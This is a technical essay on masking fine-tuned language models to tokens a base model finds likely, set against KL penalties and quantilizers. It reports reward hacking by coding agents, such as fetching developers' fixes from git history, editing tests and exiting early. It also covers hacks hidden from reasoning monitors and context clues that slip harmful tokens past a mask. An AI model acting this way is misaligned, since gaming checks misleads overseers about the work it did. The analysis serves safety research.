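# Restricting fine-tuned language models to actions their base model finds likely

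## The proposal and the background it needs

Developers build an assistant or a coding agent in two stages. They train a language model to predict text, and then they train it further on a reward. The second stage adds a great deal of skill but also produces unwanted behaviour. One proposed safeguard prevents the model, during the second stage, from choosing any next word that the original text predictor would have rated as improbable. Text predictors learn mostly from people doing ordinary things, so the hope is that a model restricted in this way will behave ordinarily too.

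### From text predictor to policy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any fine-tuning, so it just continues the text it is given. The lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* give an example from the base version of Llama 3.1. Given the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

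Reinforcement learning needs an agent that takes actions in states. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the state, with no chance involved, and the process stops at a length limit. A reward usually arrives only at the end, when a checker scores the finished text, for instance with a 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is right and a 0 if not. The policy is the model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, $\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$.

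Coding agents are slightly more complicated. In the loop that *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes, the model's response may contain a tool call, such as a shell command. The surrounding program runs the command and appends the output to the text, and the model continues from there. The state now contains text the model did not write, and a handful of tokens can have effects outside the conversation, such as deleting a directory.

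Each training step samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the samples come from the policy, the model's starting point matters a lot. Clay and colleagues rewarded small models for producing one exact film quotation (the full line containing "life is like a box of chocolates"). Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-8B did not produce it in any of 10,000 samples before training, and it still never produced it after training.

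That dependence is not a safety barrier, because a reward that gives partial credit can move a policy far from where it began, towards whatever the reward measures. The same researchers gave another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a competition maths problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. Training with an all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10.2%, while a reward with partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%.

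### Reward hacking

The reward used in training, called the proxy reward, rarely measures exactly what the designers want. The true reward is the measure of what they want. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while failing to do what the designers intended.

In coding, the usual proxy is passing a hidden set of tests, and the purpose is for the model to work out a correct fix from the code. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports a case from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The task was to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, but the copy of the project still contained the developers' later fix in its version history. The model retrieved that fix with `git show`, an everyday command that displays a stored change. It then edited the target function and checked the result, which earns the same reward as working out the fix from the code.

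The Maco-RL team responded by closing the leak. Gui closed such leaks in advance on 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, leaving no later history in the repository and no network access. Nearly every model tested still searched for the answer, first in the version history, then in git's raw storage, and finally across the whole file system. Other known hacks include editing the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status.

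Prior training in good conduct does not reliably help either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks to train models that had already gone through character training, which tries to instil a described set of values. Character training did not prevent the models from hacking on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task, so that a model can pass only by hacking.

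Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal treatment of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They found that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this condition holds only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two rewards is constant. If designers cannot write a useful proxy that is safe for every policy, the remaining option is to restrict which policies are allowed.

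The definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes this option look natural. It starts from a base policy, which is whatever ordinary behaviour the designers had in mind (it need not be a base model in the sense above). A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy $\tilde R$ yields a policy with less true reward than the base policy: $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$, where $J$ is the expected return. In the paper's traffic example, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the true objective is to reduce total commuting time. Under normal human driving, higher average speed is correlated with less commuting time. Under the definition, the proxy and the true reward can still diverge without limit in situations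 that normal driving seldom or never reaches, which is a good reason to keep the policy out of those situations.

Restricting the model to permitted tokens is not a reason to expect reward hacking to vanish. The policies that use only those tokens are all the stochastic policies of a smaller decision problem, so the result of Skalse and colleagues applies there too, unless the restriction happens to remove every point on which the two rewards disagree.

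### Staying close to a reference

Practitioners already use a KL penalty to keep a policy close to the model it started from. The penalty lowers the reward during training by an amount that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. It is large when the policy gives high probability to text that is very unlikely under the reference model. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most training on human preferences still used this penalty as of 2026, mainly to stop models from producing nonsense, repeating themselves or suddenly switching languages. In such training, the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, not the base model.

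The informal case for treating this closeness as a safety property appears in a LessWrong post, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*. The post begins with an old thought experiment about an Outcome Pump, a device that makes whatever outcome its owner describes more probable. The owner wants an elderly mother out of a burning building, and the gas main explodes and throws her out. The author notes that game-playing systems of the 2010s often failed this way and that language models seldom do, and asks whether the training objectives explain the difference. The author reviews the main training methods from 1992 to 2024 and finds a trend towards limiting how far an update may change the probabilities of actions. Suppose a model trained with such a limit has learned that carrying a grandmother out through the front door is good and leaving her inside is bad. It will generally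 not blow up the building, even if that promises a high reward, unless similar strategies have worked for it before.

The author concedes that this makes such solutions less likely but does not rule them out. The author also concedes that the methods limit change in the distribution over actions, while the goal is to limit change in the distribution over outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues have evidence that this difference matters. In all their test environments, penalising changes in the states a policy reaches gave better true reward than penalising changes in its action probabilities, and the action penalties were hard to tune in some environments.

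The argument has other weaknesses. Several of the surveyed methods limit how far the policy moves from its previous version, not from a known good base, so many small updates can add up to a large change. The argument also depends heavily on the "unless" clause. Gui thinks models learned to hunt for answers as a shortcut in training environments that leaked them, and if so, the strategy had indeed worked for them before. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that the penalty mostly acts at the level of sentences. It keeps the prose natural, but a policy can still write long, natural paragraphs that lead up to a blatant hack.

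The author also asked whether the trend would last. In agent training, it has not lasted for the penalty itself. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning and that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no reference policy at all. Lambert's own group left the penalty out after finding that a small one made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Current methods mostly control the gap between the policy under training and the slightly different version that generated the samples. This keeps training stable but does not keep the policy close to its base model.

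### The proposal and its three premises

A KL penalty discourages a policy from diverging from a reference model, but the policy can still diverge if the reward is high enough. The proposal instead sets the policy's probability to zero, at every step of reinforcement learning, for any token whose probability under a fixed reference model is below a stated threshold. The reward then determines which of the remaining tokens the policy learns to favor.

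The token mask is a form of action mask, which is also used elsewhere in reinforcement learning. In the worked example of *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), a policy gives three actions a probability of one third each, the mask forbids one, and the other two rise to one half. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used a mask in language-model training. It took the mask from a copy of the policy that was refreshed after a set number of steps, so the permitted set could change along with the policy. A frozen reference model prevents this, because rewarding a hack in training does not make it more likely under the reference.

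The threshold applies to each token separately, which is a much weaker requirement than that the whole text be probable. Qwen2-7B produced the fourteen-word film quotation in only 3.5% of samples, but that corresponds to an average probability of about 79% per word.

For the ban to make a model safe and leave it useful, three premises have to hold.

The first claim is that harmful behaviour requires actions the reference model rates as improbable. A single reward hack in which every token clears the threshold, in the context where it occurs, would show that this is not always true. If hacks are about as frequent when training with the mask as without it, the claim is also false for most hacks. The Django case seems to count against the claim, because programmers often type `git show`, but we would need to measure the probabilities to know whether a given threshold would have allowed it.

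The second premise is that useful behaviour does not need such actions. A skill that the policy learns without the mask but cannot learn with it, given the same reward and amount of training, would refute this. A skill at which the starting model rarely succeeds would not be enough. Success on the competition problem rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, but the starting model already found solutions by plain sampling, and a low enough threshold would have allowed them. Both premises depend on the threshold. Raising it blocks more hacks but also more skills, so the proposal needs a threshold at which both premises are true, and there may not be one.

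The third premise is that whenever the model acts, it is either still under the constraint or still behaving as the constraint taught it to. If developers keep the mask on after training, the premise fails wherever the model runs without it, for instance when someone loads the weights into ordinary software. If they remove the mask after training, they are relying on the policy having learned to avoid the actions it blocked. A rise in the hack rate after removal would show that the policy had not learned this.

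### Less hacking, or fewer signs of it

People who argue for such constraints often confuse the claim that a constraint prevents bad behaviour with the claim that it prevents the signs of bad behaviour. Monitors look for these signs, such as odd phrasing, peculiar commands, or a line in the model's written reasoning about getting round the tests.

The two can move in opposite directions. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run, separate from any production model, that put training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% rarer, which would have looked like a success on its own, but features of the finished solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2%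 to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant.

Google's run did not use a mask, so its figures do not carry over to a masked model. A mask removes improbable text by construction, so a drop in strange-looking output after someone turns it on is not evidence about hacking. That evidence has to come from what the model did: whether it passed a test that contradicts the task, or whether it took its patch from later commits in the repository.

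## What counts as the reference model's support

It would be simpler to drop the threshold and forbid only what the reference model would never write. But there is nothing a language model would never write. For every token $a$ the model computes a raw score $z_a$, known as a logit, and a function known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

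The softmax gives every token a positive probability in every context $s$, because an exponential is never zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite text therefore has a positive probability too. The support in the strict sense includes every finite text, so a rule to stay inside it doesn't rule any out.

Training pushes models to keep a little probability on every word, because the loss on each training token is minus the logarithm of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) therefore describes a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution. In this idealised picture, a good threshold is just above the probability that smoothing adds to each word. But real continuations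 can also be arbitrarily rare, so a threshold that removes the smoothing will usually remove some of them too.

### Effective support and four masks

The effective support of the reference model in context $s$ is the set of tokens to which it gives a probability above a stated threshold. A mask turns such a set, $A(s)$, into a constraint on the policy $\pi_\theta$:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\mathbb 1[a\in A(s)]}{\sum_{b\in A(s)}\pi_\theta(b\mid s)}$$

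The reference model determines which tokens are in $A(s)$, and the policy divides the probability among them. A token with 2% probability under the reference model can reach 99% under the policy, as long as 2% is enough to include it in $A(s)$. *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe et al., 2021) used this arrangement, with one model supplying the mask and another learning under it.

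There are four common ways to choose the set:

- Top-k: $A(s)$ is the $k$ tokens with the highest $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$.
- Top-p: $A(s)$ is the smallest set with $\sum_{a\in A(s)}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\ge p$.
- Absolute threshold: $A(s)=\{a:\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)>\epsilon\}$.
- Min-p: $A(s)=\{a:\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\ge\beta\,\max_b\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid s)\}$.

All four keep the likeliest tokens and cut off the rest. They differ in how the cut-off moves with the context.

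Suppose a coding agent has just written `git`, and only eight tokens can follow. In the confident case, the agent has said it will check for uncommitted changes, while in the unsure case it has said nothing about its plans. The probabilities below are invented, and the settings are $k=3$, $p=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.05$.

| Next token | Confident | Masks that allow it | Unsure | Masks that allow it |
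|---|---|---|---|---|
| `status` | 0.910 | all four | 0.170 | all four |
| `diff` | 0.050 | top-k, absolute, min-p | 0.160 | all four |
| `log` | 0.015 | top-k, absolute | 0.165 | all four |
| `add` | 0.012 | absolute | 0.145 | top-p, absolute, min-p |
| `show` | 0.006 | none | 0.150 | top-p, absolute, min-p |
| `commit` | 0.004 | none | 0.120 | top-p, absolute, min-p |
| `stash` | 0.002 | none | 0.081 | absolute, min-p |
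| `push` | 0.001 | none | 0.009 | min-p |

When the reference model is confident, top-p is the strictest mask and the absolute threshold is the loosest. Top-p leaves only one token in this case, so the policy has to write `status` whatever the reward. When the reference model is unsure, top-k is the strictest and min-p the loosest. The model in the Django case used `git show` to fetch the developers' fix. In this example, all four masks block `show` when the reference model is confident, but three of them allow it when the model is unsure. So whether `git show` counts as likely under the base model depends on both the context and the mask.

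Top-p and an absolute probability threshold can also allow very different sets of words in real models. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document begins with "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 blocks every other surname. After "The", top-p allows more than ten thousand words, and an absolute threshold would have to be impractically small to allow as many. An absolute threshold can also block every token. For example, if 200 tokens each have a probability of 0.005, a threshold of 0.01 blocks them all. It therefore needs a fallback, such as always allowing the most likely token.

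A threshold has to be stated together with the temperature, the number that divides the logits before the softmax, because a high temperature flattens the distribution and can change which tokens the threshold allows. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". The next word is "light" with probability 98.3% at temperature 1 and 34.4% at temperature 3. A top-p mask at 0.9 allows only "light" at temperature 1, but at temperature 3 it also allows "water", "moisture" and "a". Min-p allows only "light" and "sunlight" at temperature 3. *Turning Up the Heat* also reports that min-p gives better text, which *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes.

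Very low thresholds make a mask sensitive to numerical error. Developers usually sample text with one program and compute training updates with another, and the two produce slightly different probabilities from the same weights. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the resulting error in a token's log-probability. The bound is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it is nearly zero for very likely tokens and largest for rare ones. To keep training stable, the paper cuts off the unreliable tail using min-p with $\beta=e^{-13}$, about two in a million. Its mask comes from the current policy, not from a frozen reference model, but a safety mask with a threshold that low would be subject to the same errors. A borderline token could then be allowed in one program and masked in the other.

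### Token, text, action and outcome

People who worry about improbable behaviour usually mean something larger than a single token, and its probability can be very different from those of the individual tokens.

A text's probability, as before, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An action in the world, such as deleting the directory `build`, can come about through many texts: `rm -r build`, `rm -rf ./build`, a line of Python. Its probability is the sum over all of them. An outcome, such as the loss of a week's work, also depends on the world:

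$$P(o\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\Pr(o\mid y)$$

The last factor does not come from the reference model. The same deletion is harmless if there is a backup and disastrous otherwise, but the reference model gives the command the same probability in both cases if the context doesn't mention backups.

Suppose a text has ten tokens, each with probability $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. At each step, at most one other token can be more likely, because two would bring the total above 1. So every token in the text passes top-k for any $k$ of 2 or more. That other token can have probability at most 0.63, so every token in the text also passes top-p at 0.9 and min-p at any $\beta$ up to 0.58. Each also passes any absolute threshold below 0.37. But the whole text has probability $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000.

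Suppose a harmless sentence about Donald Knuth, the computer scientist, has ten tokens. Nine have probability 0.9, and "Knuth" has probability 0.001 because "Trump" has probability 0.96. The whole sentence has probability $0.9^9\times0.001$, about 1 in 2,600, which makes it more than eight times as likely as the first text. Yet top-p, min-p and the absolute threshold all block the sentence at the settings in the table.

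Applying the threshold to whole texts does not solve this. A text's probability shrinks with its length, so a fixed threshold would block every sufficiently long text. A thousand tokens with probability 0.37 each have a joint probability of about $e^{-1000}$, even though the text may be ordinary. A fairer test compares a text's negative log-probability per token with the entropy rate, which is the average for the model's own samples. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes typical sequences in these terms. But this test averages over the whole text, so a long, ordinary answer can pass despite containing one very unlikely command.

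Conversely, an action can be nearly certain even when each of its possible first tokens is unlikely. If it has 200 equally likely first tokens, each has a probability of at most 0.005. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) makes a similar point against ranking texts by their own probability, which penalises a token for having many good alternatives. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up the probability of all correct answers to a question and applying a threshold to the total. That works when a checker can recognise a correct answer. Applying the same idea to harm would require a checker that recognises harm, and a good enough checker would reduce the need for a mask.

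In their experiments, reinforcement learning also left some models less certain, on average, about the next token but more certain about the final answer.

### What rescaling does to whole texts

Masking forbidden tokens in a reference model removes the texts that contain them and also changes the relative probabilities of the remaining texts, because the mask rescales the token probabilities at every step. Most research on this effect concerns grammar-constrained decoding, in which a program masks any token that would make the output break a formal grammar, such as the syntax of a database query.

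Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, asked the model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. Without a constraint, it produced one about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model assigned 0 and 1 about equal probability as the first digit, and the grammar allowed both. Once the model had written 0, the grammar forced it to write four more zeros, although the model assigned 00000 an extremely low probability.

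The arithmetic is easiest with a version from Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, where every digit has probability one half. There are 17 legal strings, all equally likely, so each should get 1/17. The mask gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. To see why, let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$. Then the masked model gives a text the probability

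$$P_{\text{mask}}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{\prod_t Z_t(y)}$$

The string 00000 has an original probability of 1/32. The first step allows both digits, so $Z_1=1$, and each of the other four steps allows only one, so $Z_t=1/2$. The product of the $Z_t$ is 1/16, and dividing 1/32 by it gives a new probability of 1/2. Every string that starts with 1 has $Z_t=1$ at every step and stays at 1/32. Masking and rescaling therefore boost exactly the texts along which masking removed the most probability.

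To sample correctly, the sampler would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that an unconstrained continuation after that token would satisfy the grammar. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality. A mask replaces it with 1 whenever any legal continuation exists, however unlikely.

Unlike a grammar, a support mask always allows the most likely token (given the fallback for absolute thresholds), so the policy cannot get completely stuck. But $Z_t$ still varies from step to step, so the distortion remains. Kempton and Burrell (2025) call it local normalization distortion in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*. Top-p limits how much each step can add to this distortion, because $Z_t$ can never fall below $p$, whereas top-k can remove most of the probability when the distribution is flat.

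The choice of cutoff could matter for safety. Suppose an agent has written the first half of a bad plan. The reference model gives probability 0.3 to the token that continues the plan and splits the other 0.7 evenly among 100 different ways to stop or change course, at 0.007 each. With the settings from the table, the absolute threshold and min-p remove all 100, so continuing becomes certain. Top-k keeps two of them, and the probability of continuing rises to about 96%. Top-p keeps 86, and the probability rises only to about 33%. These numbers are invented, but the same effect can occur when there is one likely way to continue and many different ways to stop.

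Researchers have found several ways to undo the distortion. The simplest is rejection sampling, which draws whole texts from the unmasked model and discards those that break the rule. This is exact but wasteful. In a test reported in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), only 2 of 500 samples fitted a grammar for database test files. Under a support constraint, longer texts are more likely to be discarded. If a mask removes 1% of the probability at each step, the probability that a 1,000-token text sampled from the reference model contains no blocked token is $0.99^{1000}$, about 1 in 23,000.

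Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, records the probability lost behind each prefix and corrects later samples accordingly. It converges to the right distribution, but Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that after 100 samples on their task it was further from the target than plain masking. They instead cut a finished text at a random point, regenerate the rest under the mask, and accept or reject the new version according to its probability under the unmasked model. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) keeps rejection sampling exact but rules out every illegal branch encountered during sampling. On its software-testing tasks, this cut the rejection rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, while an older adaptive method could still reject over 99% after 1,000. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate the missing factor, and report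 a divergence from the target four to five times lower than with masking, at nearly the same speed. Their estimate relies on the state of a grammar parser, which a support mask does not have.

It is unclear whether designers should want the correction. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, versions of top-k and top-p normalised over whole texts mostly performed worse than the ordinary versions. Reinforcement learning can also reduce the need for it. The reward applies to whole texts, so the policy can learn to avoid openings that lead to bad endings, but only if the reward penalises those endings. If a hack earns high reward, training and the distortion can both make the hack more likely.

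### How the prompt changes the allowed set

Every probability above is conditional on the context, so the allowed set also depends on it. A text predictor continues whatever kind of document the context appears to come from. If the context looks like part of an attack script, the likely next tokens are ones that continue the script.

A few clues in the context can raise a harmful token's probability above the threshold. Suppose the reference model assigns probability to only two kinds of document, ordinary scripts and sabotage, and sabotage starts at 0.001. A certain harmful token has probability 0.5 in sabotage and zero in ordinary scripts, so its overall probability is 0.0005, and an absolute threshold of 0.01 blocks it. Then three clues appear in the context, each with probability 0.5 in sabotage and 0.05 in ordinary scripts. Each clue multiplies the odds of sabotage by ten, so the two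 kinds of document become about equally likely. The harmful token now has probability 0.25, and the mask allows it.

The clues could come from a user, a web page the agent has read, a repository full of earlier cheating, or the policy itself. Each clue has a probability of at least 0.05 given the text before it, so the policy is allowed to write all three and then the harmful token. No single step looks unusual, even though the whole sequence has a probability of only about 1 in 16,000 under the reference model. If the clues come from elsewhere, the policy's whole response is just the harmful token, which has a probability of 0.25, so even the probability of the whole response doesn't reveal the problem.

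Repetition has a similar effect. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p, found that each time a phrase is repeated, another repetition becomes more likely. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, including randomly sampled ones. An action that passes the mask once may therefore be more likely to pass again.

Designers can give the reference model a different context from the policy's. For example, Martin and colleagues trained a policy to generate questions about pictures. The policy received the picture and the desired answer, while the reference model, GPT-2, received only 100 example questions and the words generated so far. A malicious web page cannot influence a reference model that never receives it, but that model also lacks the context that makes unusual tokens sensible. A prompt that mentions *The Art of Computer Programming* makes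 "Knuth" a likely surname after "Donald", but a reference model without the prompt will still block it.

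## What a mask bounds, compared with a KL penalty and a quantilizer

A mask determines which texts a policy can write, but not how often it writes each one. Suppose a reference model would delete a user's files once in a billion runs, using only tokens that clear the threshold. A policy that deletes them on every run still satisfies the mask. KL penalties and quantilizers do limit frequencies, but in very different ways.

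### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, training with a KL penalty maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\tilde R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty (unrelated to the $\beta$ in min-p). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximises this:

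$$\pi^*(y)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde R(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving the formula for the reward gives $\tilde R(y)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

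The exponential is positive and finite for any finite reward, so $\pi^*$ has the same support as the reference model, but the frequencies can change enormously. Suppose one text has a reward of 1, every other text has a reward of 0, and the reference model writes the rewarded text once in a billion samples. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula multiplies the text's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so $\pi^*$ still writes it only about once in 45,000 samples. At $\beta=0.04$, the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, and $\pi^*$ writes the text 98.6% of the time.

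This happens because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of a text's rarity. A policy that always writes $y$ incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. For a one-in-a-billion text the logarithm is 20.7, so at $\beta=0.04$ the penalty is 0.83, less than the reward of 1. A hard cap on the divergence has the same weakness. A policy within 10 nats of the reference model can do half the time something that the reference model does once in a billion runs.

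### The best policy under a mask

With no penalty at all, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. A mask only narrows the choice:

$$y^*=\arg\max_{y:\ \text{every token allowed}}\tilde R(y)$$

Once a text has passed the mask, its reference probability no longer matters. Suppose two allowed texts have rewards of 0.90 and 0.91, and the reference model generates the second a trillion times less often than the first. The optimal policy under the mask generates only the second. Under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.04$, the second text would need a reward about 1.1 higher than the first to become equally common.

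Training can fall short of this optimum, as with the film quotation that Qwen3-8B never produced, but that limit comes from the training method. The mask itself guarantees much less. If every token in a text of $T$ tokens has a reference probability above $\epsilon$, the whole text has a reference probability above $\epsilon^T$. The policy can give it a probability of at most 1, so

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}<\epsilon^{-T}$$

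For a single token and $\epsilon=0.05$, the limit is a factor of 20. For 20 tokens, roughly the length of a long shell command, it is $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$. Raising the threshold to 0.2, which leaves at most four choices at each step, still allows a factor of about $10^{14}$.

The formula applies only to an absolute threshold whose fallback is never used, since a fallback token can have a probability below $\epsilon$. The other masks set a lower minimum probability or none. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, top-p at 0.9 can in the worst case admit a token with a probability of about one in a million, and min-p at 0.05 can admit one with a probability of about one in two million. Top-k sets no minimum. If the reference model gives almost all the probability to one token, $k=2$ still admits the second most likely token, however improbable it is.

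### The quantilizer's guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the best-scoring action. It ranks the actions in a reference distribution by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction $q$. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the probabilities. Actions above the cut-off get $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/q$, the action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left, and the rest get zero. So the quantilizer's distribution $Q$ never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

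Now let $c(y)\ge0$ be any cost that the proxy reward leaves out, such as lost files. Then

$$\mathbb E_Q[c]=\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y)\le\frac1q\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,c(y)=\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c]$$

This holds even if $c$ is unknown. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the reference distribution's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If the reference model deletes the files once in a billion runs, a 0.01-quantilizer will delete them at most once in ten million. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, quantilizing is also the optimal strategy among those that limit cost this way.

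The same derivation works for a mask, with $\epsilon^{-T}$ in place of $1/q$. For a single-token action, a mask with $\epsilon=0.05$ gives the same guarantee as a 0.05-quantilizer. For a 20-token action, it guarantees only that expected cost rises by a factor of at most about $10^{26}$, which is useless. No single factor holds for texts of every length. Carey notes that as $q$ approaches zero, a quantilizer picks the best action in the support. An optimiser under a mask likewise picks the best action in the effective support.

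Quantilizers have the same problem when they make many small choices. Suppose a trading agent places one order a day, and 10% of orders in the reference distribution are of a certain kind. One such order is harmless, but ten in a row crash the market. If the days are independent, this happens under the reference distribution once in $10^{10}$ ten-day periods. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each day can place that kind of order every day, because this raises its daily probability only tenfold, from 10% to 100%. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decisions over many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy. But when the states are texts, their number grows exponentially with length, so an algorithm that is efficient in the number of states is impractical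 for a language model.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a simpler approximation, which samples $N$ outputs from a language model and returns the best. The chance that a given text $y$ appears among the $N$ samples is at most $N\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the expected harm is at most $N$ times that of the reference model, whatever the length of the text.

The limit applies to good texts as well. If the base model produces a correct proof once in a million attempts, picking the best of 1,000 samples will produce it at most once in 1,000 tries. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. A quantilizer also takes a lot of compute, since drawing 1,000 samples gives only about 10 bits of selection. The main advantage of a mask over a quantilizer is that it puts no comparable limit on useful texts.

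The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on the reference distribution. If the reference model does serious harm in 1% of cases, a 0.01-quantilizer may do it every time. A model trained to predict text may also behave quite differently in unfamiliar situations. Carey adds the condition that the part of the true reward the proxy leaves out must have an upper limit. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a large hidden benefit and the other half an equally large hidden harm. The average is zero, so the reference distribution looks fine, but a 0.5-quantilizer might select the harmful half. If the omitted part of the reward has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

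Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing them. In the pinball task, the proxy was the game score, and the true objective also included a hidden penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. Agents trained only on the proxy gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on a hopping-robot task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. These quantilizers were networks trained to copy the best-scoring runs, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

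### Rare texts with enormous rewards

The examples so far used rewards between 0 and 1. A KL penalty can fail much more badly if the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential:

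$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0$$

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reference model's reward $X$ is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high expected reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof raises the probability of rewards above some large $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average. The divergence is roughly $\frac ct\log\frac1{\Pr(X>t)}$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ increases.

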